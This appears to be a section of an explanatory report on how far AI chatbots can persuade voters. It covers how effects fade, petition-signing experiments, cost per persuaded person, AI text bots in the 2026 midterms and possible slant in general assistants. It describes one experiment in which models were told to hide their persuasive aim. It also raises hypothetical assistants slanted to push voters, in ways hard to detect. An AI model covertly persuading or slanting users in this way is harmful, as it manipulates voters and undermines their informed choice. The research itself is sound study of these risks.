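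The amount of information may matter more. A canvasser with a script covers one or two issues, while the most persuasive chatbots in the British experiments made 22 checkable claims per conversation. If voters ignore campaigns because they have heard the arguments before, a chatbot that offers unfamiliar facts and answers their particular objections might do better. It would have less new information to offer in a race between two famous candidates, which is consistent with the small shifts that Lin and colleagues found in the US presidential race. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that campaigns could develop more persuasive tactics.

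The effect of a long, informative conversation is hard to isolate because the voter partly controls how it goes. Fresh and Shin (2026) point out in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* that random assignment reveals the effect of being assigned to a type of conversation, not the effect of what the two sides say in it. A curious person who asks a chatbot many questions will get more information than someone who gives one-word replies. The average effect among survey participants may therefore overstate the same chatbot's effect on less interested voters.

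### How quickly persuasion fades

Some campaign contact persuades people at first, especially when it comes months before a general election. Kalla and Broockman gathered four cases in which researchers measured the effect in percentage points of support, then measured it again later. In three of them, researchers also tested the same kind of contact close to the election.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured soon after | Early contact, measured later | Late contact, measured soon after |
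|---|---|---|---|
| TV ads for Governor Rick Perry of Texas | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Mailers in state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Canvassing in Ohio's 2016 Senate race | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing in a 2015 Washington state legislative race | 5.8 | 1.9 | Not measured |

Only the effects in the first column were statistically distinguishable from zero. Gerber and colleagues (2011) reported that the Perry ads lost their effect within a week. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found in a field experiment that online ads had little effect on precinct vote shares. They cite the Gerber study and one by Hill and colleagues (2013) as evidence that persuasion in general elections fades quickly.

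Conversations with AI appear to have more lasting effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that an effect of 0.363 scale points fell to 0.206 after five weeks, so 57 percent remained. On one yes-or-no measure, however, their effect fell from about 13 percentage points to 5, so only 38 percent remained. The fraction that lasts therefore depends partly on how researchers measure opinion.

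These fractions allow a rough estimate of how much effect a conversation held a month before a vote would still have on voting day. The average British shift of 9.4 points on the agreement scale would shrink to between 3.4 and 3.9 points. In the US election experiment, stated support for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a pro-Harris chat. If between 36 and 57 percent of that rise lasted, a campaign would have about 8 to 12 extra supporters for every 1,000 conversations. That estimate may be too high, because the fractions come from opinions about policies. Preferences between candidates could revert faster while both campaigns keep reminding voters of the reasons for their original choice.

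The estimate is much less certain for other dates, because two measurements do not determine how the effect declines between or after them. Suppose 40 percent of an effect remains after 30 days. If the effect shrinks by the same proportion every day, 74 percent is left after 10 days and 6 percent after 90. But the effect could also drop to 40 percent in the first week and then stay there, in which case a conversation three months before the election would have as much effect on election day as one 10 days before. A third measurement would help distinguish these cases. People who have just talked to the chatbot may also report a bigger change than they feel, so some of the early drop may not be forgetting.

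Campaigns could try to avoid decay by waiting until the last days, but the field experiments suggest that voters are harder to persuade by then. Early voting eases this problem by shortening the time between an early message and the ballot. In the Acronym experiment, the gap between the ads' effects on Biden and Trump leaners was largest in early voting, although Aggarwal and colleagues had not planned that analysis.

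Pons's experiment shows that a short conversation can still affect votes two years afterwards. In the precincts assigned to canvassers, Hollande's party gained 0.94 and 0.73 percentage points in the two rounds of the parliamentary elections a month later, and 0.37 points in the European elections of 2014. The later elections had different candidates and lower stakes, so the differences between these numbers don't simply measure how fast the effect faded.

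### From opinions to actions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured what people did after talking to an AI. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, several leading models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as electoral reform, child poverty and nuclear war. The researchers told the models not to reveal that aim. A control group discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling. To count as having signed, participants had to open a separate website and submit their name and email address.

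The conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the second, they also raised the share of people who gave a small sum to the petition's sponsor by 6.1 points.

The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of the eight at producing signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points when the AI could choose among all the strategies.

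This evidence that attitudes are separate from behavior is weaker than it may appear. The correlations compare versions of the AI, so they do not show that people who changed their minds failed to act. They are also imprecise. By a rough calculation, the true value of the first could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. In the second experiment, all eight strategies were about equally effective at getting people to sign, so there was little variation in signing for attitudes to predict.

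Hackenburg and colleagues also found that attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from people who already did. This supports the skeptics' case because it suggests that people who change their minds may not act on it, and that large shifts in opinion may reveal little about behavior. But it also weakens their case, because a campaign can win votes without changing anyone's mind.

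Mobilization has worked better than persuasion in field experiments. Working America's canvassers raised turnout by nearly 2 percentage points in North Carolina in 2016, and Kalla and Broockman estimate that the canvassers would have gained fewer net votes by trying to persuade people instead. But each success adds less to the margin, because turning out a supporter who would otherwise have stayed home changes it by one vote, while converting an opponent's voter changes it by two.

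Signing a petition is also much easier than voting. Participants could sign within a minute of the conversation, on the same device, while a voter may have to remember to act weeks later. The chatbots in the US election experiment had only a slight effect on stated turnout.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues recorded petitions and donations, while Lin and colleagues and Chen and colleagues relied on what people said in surveys. None of them measured officially recorded votes. Researchers could test whether chatbots raise turnout by matching participants to voter files, as Aggarwal and colleagues did for ads. Because ballots are secret, researchers testing the effect on vote choice would probably have to offer a chatbot in some precincts but not others, then compare the official results.

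## Whether persuasive AI can reach enough voters

In the experiments described so far, researchers paid people to talk to a chatbot. A campaign has to find its own audience, and skeptics think it will never reach most voters. In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting or rejecting it. Survey experiments measure acceptance among people who have received the message, but cannot show how many would receive it in ordinary life.

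Ben Tappin, who co-led the large British experiments, argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that some digital content reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the best messages are rarely that much more persuasive than average ones. An average message with a huge audience therefore usually has a larger total effect than an excellent one with an ordinary audience. By this reasoning, a chatbot that is 1.5 times as persuasive as an ad will still have a smaller total effect if the ad reaches a hundred times as many people.

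Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this argument. They write in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that text conversations as long as those in their experiments are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, and that platforms' identity checks may keep AI away from some of the people it is meant to persuade. However, participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* talked on average for much longer than they had to, which suggests that they found the discussions engaging. But they had already signed up for a study, so this is better evidence that a chatbot can keep people talking than that it can get them to start.

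### The price of a persuaded person

In a paper since published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated what both of Zaller's steps would cost outside a survey. They based the estimate on their college tuition experiment, in which the video and the chatbot each still had an effect of about 5 percentage points after five weeks.

For the video, Chen and colleagues considered YouTube ads that viewers cannot skip. People pay less attention to an ad than to a video that a researcher has asked them to watch, so the team asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the survey effect would remain. The median answer was 14 percent, and the answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent. The team used the 1 percent figure, which cuts the effect to 0.05 percentage points, or one person in every 2,000. Practitioners put the price of such ads in the 2024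 campaign at $50 per 1,000 views, or 5 cents each. Persuading one person therefore costs $0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100.

Chen and colleagues used three methods to recruit people for the chatbot conversations. They spent $199.74 on Meta ads that invited people to chat, and got 55 conversations. A second Meta ad offered $1 for a chat and produced 102 conversations for $264.35 in advertising and gift cards. On Prolific, a conversation cost $2.39. Running the chatbot added only about 5 cents per conversation. They assumed that each conversation would have the full 5-point effect, so they divided the cost of a conversation by 0.05.

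Their comparison thus counts 1 percent of the survey effect for ads but 100 percent for chatbots. The last column of the table shows the result if both keep 14 percent.

| Method | Cost per viewing or conversation | Published cost per persuaded person | Cost if both keep 14 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chat through a Meta ad, no payment | $3.68 | $74 | $530 |
| Chat through a Meta ad offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 | $380 |
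| Chat through Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $340 |

Treating ads and chatbots the same way reverses their ranking, because a chatbot conversation costs roughly 50 to 75 times as much as showing someone an ad and had about the same effect in the survey. Even if only the ads are adjusted, the figure for ads is $7, compared with $48 to $74 for chatbots.

The experts were asked only about ads, so the right discount for chatbots is unknown. It could be smaller than the one for ads, since a person who chooses to chat is probably paying attention. But Chen and colleagues found that people recruited through Meta engaged less than those on Prolific, and they counted a conversation as soon as someone typed one message. Counting only people who typed at least two messages raises the cost of the paid Meta chats from $53 to about $73. Better models would lower costs. If the newer models' 1.5-to-1 advantage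 over a video ad on immigration lasted five weeks, the published range for chatbots would fall to between $32 and $49.

Chen and colleagues call these figures costs per vote, but the experiment measured opinions about a policy. Someone can change their mind about college tuition and still vote for the same candidate. At $7 per vote, the $8.9 million that Acronym spent on digital ads in 2020 would have gained more than 1.2 million votes in an experiment that covered 2 million people. None of the field experiments suggests an effect that large. Winning a vote through ads probably costs much more than $7, and there is no reason to think chatbots are different.

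### What low engagement means for a close election

The exercise also shows how few people accept an invitation to chat. Of the 8,253 users who saw the paid Meta ad, 73, or 0.9 percent, typed at least two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the ad to 130 million people, about half of American adults, would produce 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes. They say this estimate may be an upper bound, because a university ran the ads and people respond more readily to universities than to other sponsors.

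At the prices they paid, reaching those 130 million people would cost about $4.2 million, a tiny part of what presidential campaigns spend on online ads. Prices would probably rise with demand, but the main limit is people's willingness to talk to an AI. Prolific would reach far fewer people, with about 110,000 active American users who would yield about 5,500 votes. YouTube estimates that a month of ads could reach 42 million people. That would persuade 21,000 of them if the ads keep 1 percent of the effect they had in surveys, or 294,000 if they keep 14 percent.

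Fewer votes can decide an election in a single state. If all the adults in a state of 5 million adults saw the Meta ad, the estimate of 57,000 votes would fall to about 2,200. If the chatbot also kept only 14 percent of its survey effect, the estimate would fall to about 310. Al Franken won Minnesota's US Senate seat in 2008 by 312 votes. A campaign could have bought that much advertising for about $160,000, so even a small response could decide such a race.

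Races that close are rare, however, and campaigns cannot reliably identify them in advance. If the margin is 20,000 votes, a chatbot recruiting voters this way falls far short even if its effect on them is as large as the survey measured. Low engagement is therefore strong evidence that campaign chatbots will not swing a national vote by a wide margin, but weaker evidence that they will never decide an election.

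### Text-message bots in the 2026 midterms

Since Chen and colleagues ran their ads, campaigns have started texting the invitation to voters, who can start a conversation by replying instead of clicking on an ad.

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, the group Defend Our Courts and the technology company Convos used an AI assistant to support the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. They texted more than 1.1 million voters they had identified as undecided, and over 10,000 responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The response rate was about 0.9 percent, almost the same as for the paid Meta ad.

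In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, a single conversation raised stated support for a candidate by 1.4 to 7.2 percentage points. If all 10,000 people had a full conversation, that would mean 140 to 720 extra supporters before any of the effect faded. The real number was probably lower, because a reply may be only a single question or a request to stop. Taylor won the race easily.

A company that sells these systems reports more replies, but few long conversations. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* reported in July 2026 that, according to Marty Santalucia of the AI texting firm Vector Political, 5 to 10 percent of people reply and 10 to 20 percent of those exchange 10 or more texts. That means 0.5 to 2 percent of recipients have a long exchange. His firm had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts.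 These are the vendor's own figures, but they are consistent with the results from Wisconsin and Meta.

The number of campaigns using such tools grew quickly. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and hoped for more than 100 in 2026; by July it had about half that many. Four days before the midterms, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that a growing number of campaigns were experimenting with AI conversations. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in heavily Republican West Virginia, called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used the chatbots to hear from more voters. The systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, so staff and volunteers' time no longer limits how many voters a campaign can talk to, but voters' willingness to talk still does.

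That number could fall as the texts multiply. Jessica Alter, whose nonprofit Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that political texting worked until campaigns overused it, though she thought it could still help turnout. Many voters may also dislike the idea of a persuasive bot. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people to imagine a campaigner or an AI chatbot contacting them to change their opinion on an issue, and reports that respondents in the US and UK penalized both the use of AI and the attempt to persuade.

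California and North Dakota require campaigns to disclose in the first message that they are using a virtual assistant. Such rules may have more effect on whether people reply than on whether they are persuaded. In the tuition experiment, a chatbot that identified itself as an AI was about as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. But as Hedrih (2026) points out in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, people may have seen the AI as neutral because they met it in a scientific study, and a campaign's bot won't have that advantage.

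Counts of conversations and election results cannot show how many votes the midterm bots gained, because campaigns choose whom to text and the voters who reply may differ from those who don't. A campaign could easily test the effect on turnout by not texting a random tenth of its phone list.

AI can also reach people who never agree to a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that AI writes a growing share of social media posts and that users summon chatbots into public political arguments, where others can read the replies. In the British experiments, a written AI message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation, so a campaign could use such messages to reach far more people, with less effect on each. But participants in those experiments were paid to read the message. On social media, it would compete with everything else in the feed, as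 campaign ads already do.

### Voters who consult chatbots on their own

General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude don't have to recruit an audience, because hundreds of millions of people already use them each week. Stanford University's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that 10 to 15 percent of Americans use chatbots to learn about elections, based on surveys more recent than the one behind Simon and Altay's figure of 7 percent. The surveys asked different questions, so they don't measure growth precisely, but political use no longer looks negligible.

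How often these people ask chatbots about politics is less clear. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate of 650,000 political questions to chatbots every week, from research commissioned by a Democratic-aligned public relations firm. If 10 percent of American adults, or about 26 million people, asked all those questions, they would average about one question each every 40 weeks. Either most of them ask very rarely, perhaps just before they vote, or the estimate misses many of their questions.

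In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested an assistant designed to inform voters without persuading them. In October 2024 they recruited 1,463 California voters and assigned each a ballot measure on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties. Half could question a chatbot that took its answers from the state's official voter guide, and half used the digital guide itself. Chatbot users did 18 percent better on in-depth questions and were about half as likely to be highly confident in a wrong answer. They were also 73 percent more likely to look into other measures when given the chance, so a chatbot may lead people to seek out more political information.

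A week later, the two groups scored equally well on a quiz taken without either tool. After the election, Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on self-reported turnout or on which way people voted. This is only weak support for the skeptics, because the estimates for vote direction were imprecise. Both groups also had access to the same balanced information, so the experiment could not show what a chatbot that favors one side would do.

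Such a chatbot could have a much larger audience than a campaign's bot. Suppose 10 to 15 percent of American adults, or 26 to 39 million people, consulted assistants that all leaned the same way. A net shift of 0.15 to 0.22 percentage points in their votes would equal the 57,000 votes in the Meta calculation, and that shift is less than a twentieth of the effect that Chen and colleagues assumed for a campaign's chatbot. People who ask an assistant for help have already taken Zaller's first step, so the exposure argument is weak here.

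People also return to these assistants, which could matter because the effect of a single conversation fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again 5 to 10 months after the conversations. The AI's effect on policy opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The researchers do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it, but an assistant that someone consults every week has more chances to do either than a campaign bot that texts once.

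None of this shows that general assistants are pushing voters toward one party, but someone could make them do so. Chen and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that malicious actors who gained control of AI systems could exploit people's reliance on them for election advice. A developer could also introduce a slant, deliberately or not. Researchers can look for a crude slant by asking a public assistant the same questions many times. It would be harder to detect a slant that appeared only with certain users or that lay in what the assistant left out.

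### Whether rival campaigns cancel out

If both parties deploy equally persuasive chatbots, much of their effect should cancel out. Estimates from Lin and colleagues imply that if each side in a US presidential race held 100,000 conversations with similar voters, the pro-Harris chatbot would gain about 2,100 supporters and the pro-Trump chatbot about 1,400. The 200,000 conversations would therefore produce a net gain of about 700 supporters for Harris. Rival campaigns might also talk to the same people, because so few voters reply to either.

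Opposing campaigns' AI persuasion is less likely to cancel out when one side adopts the technology first. Experts told NPR that Republicans were adapting to AI faster than Democrats, partly because Democrats worry more about its effects on workers and the environment. In a local race, one candidate may use a chatbot while the other has never considered it. Local races are also where a few hundred votes are most likely to matter and voters know least about the candidates.

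Equal access to persuasive AI would not remove every imbalance. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* suggests that if both sides rely on the same few AI companies, influence could shift to those companies, because they decide which positions their models will argue for.
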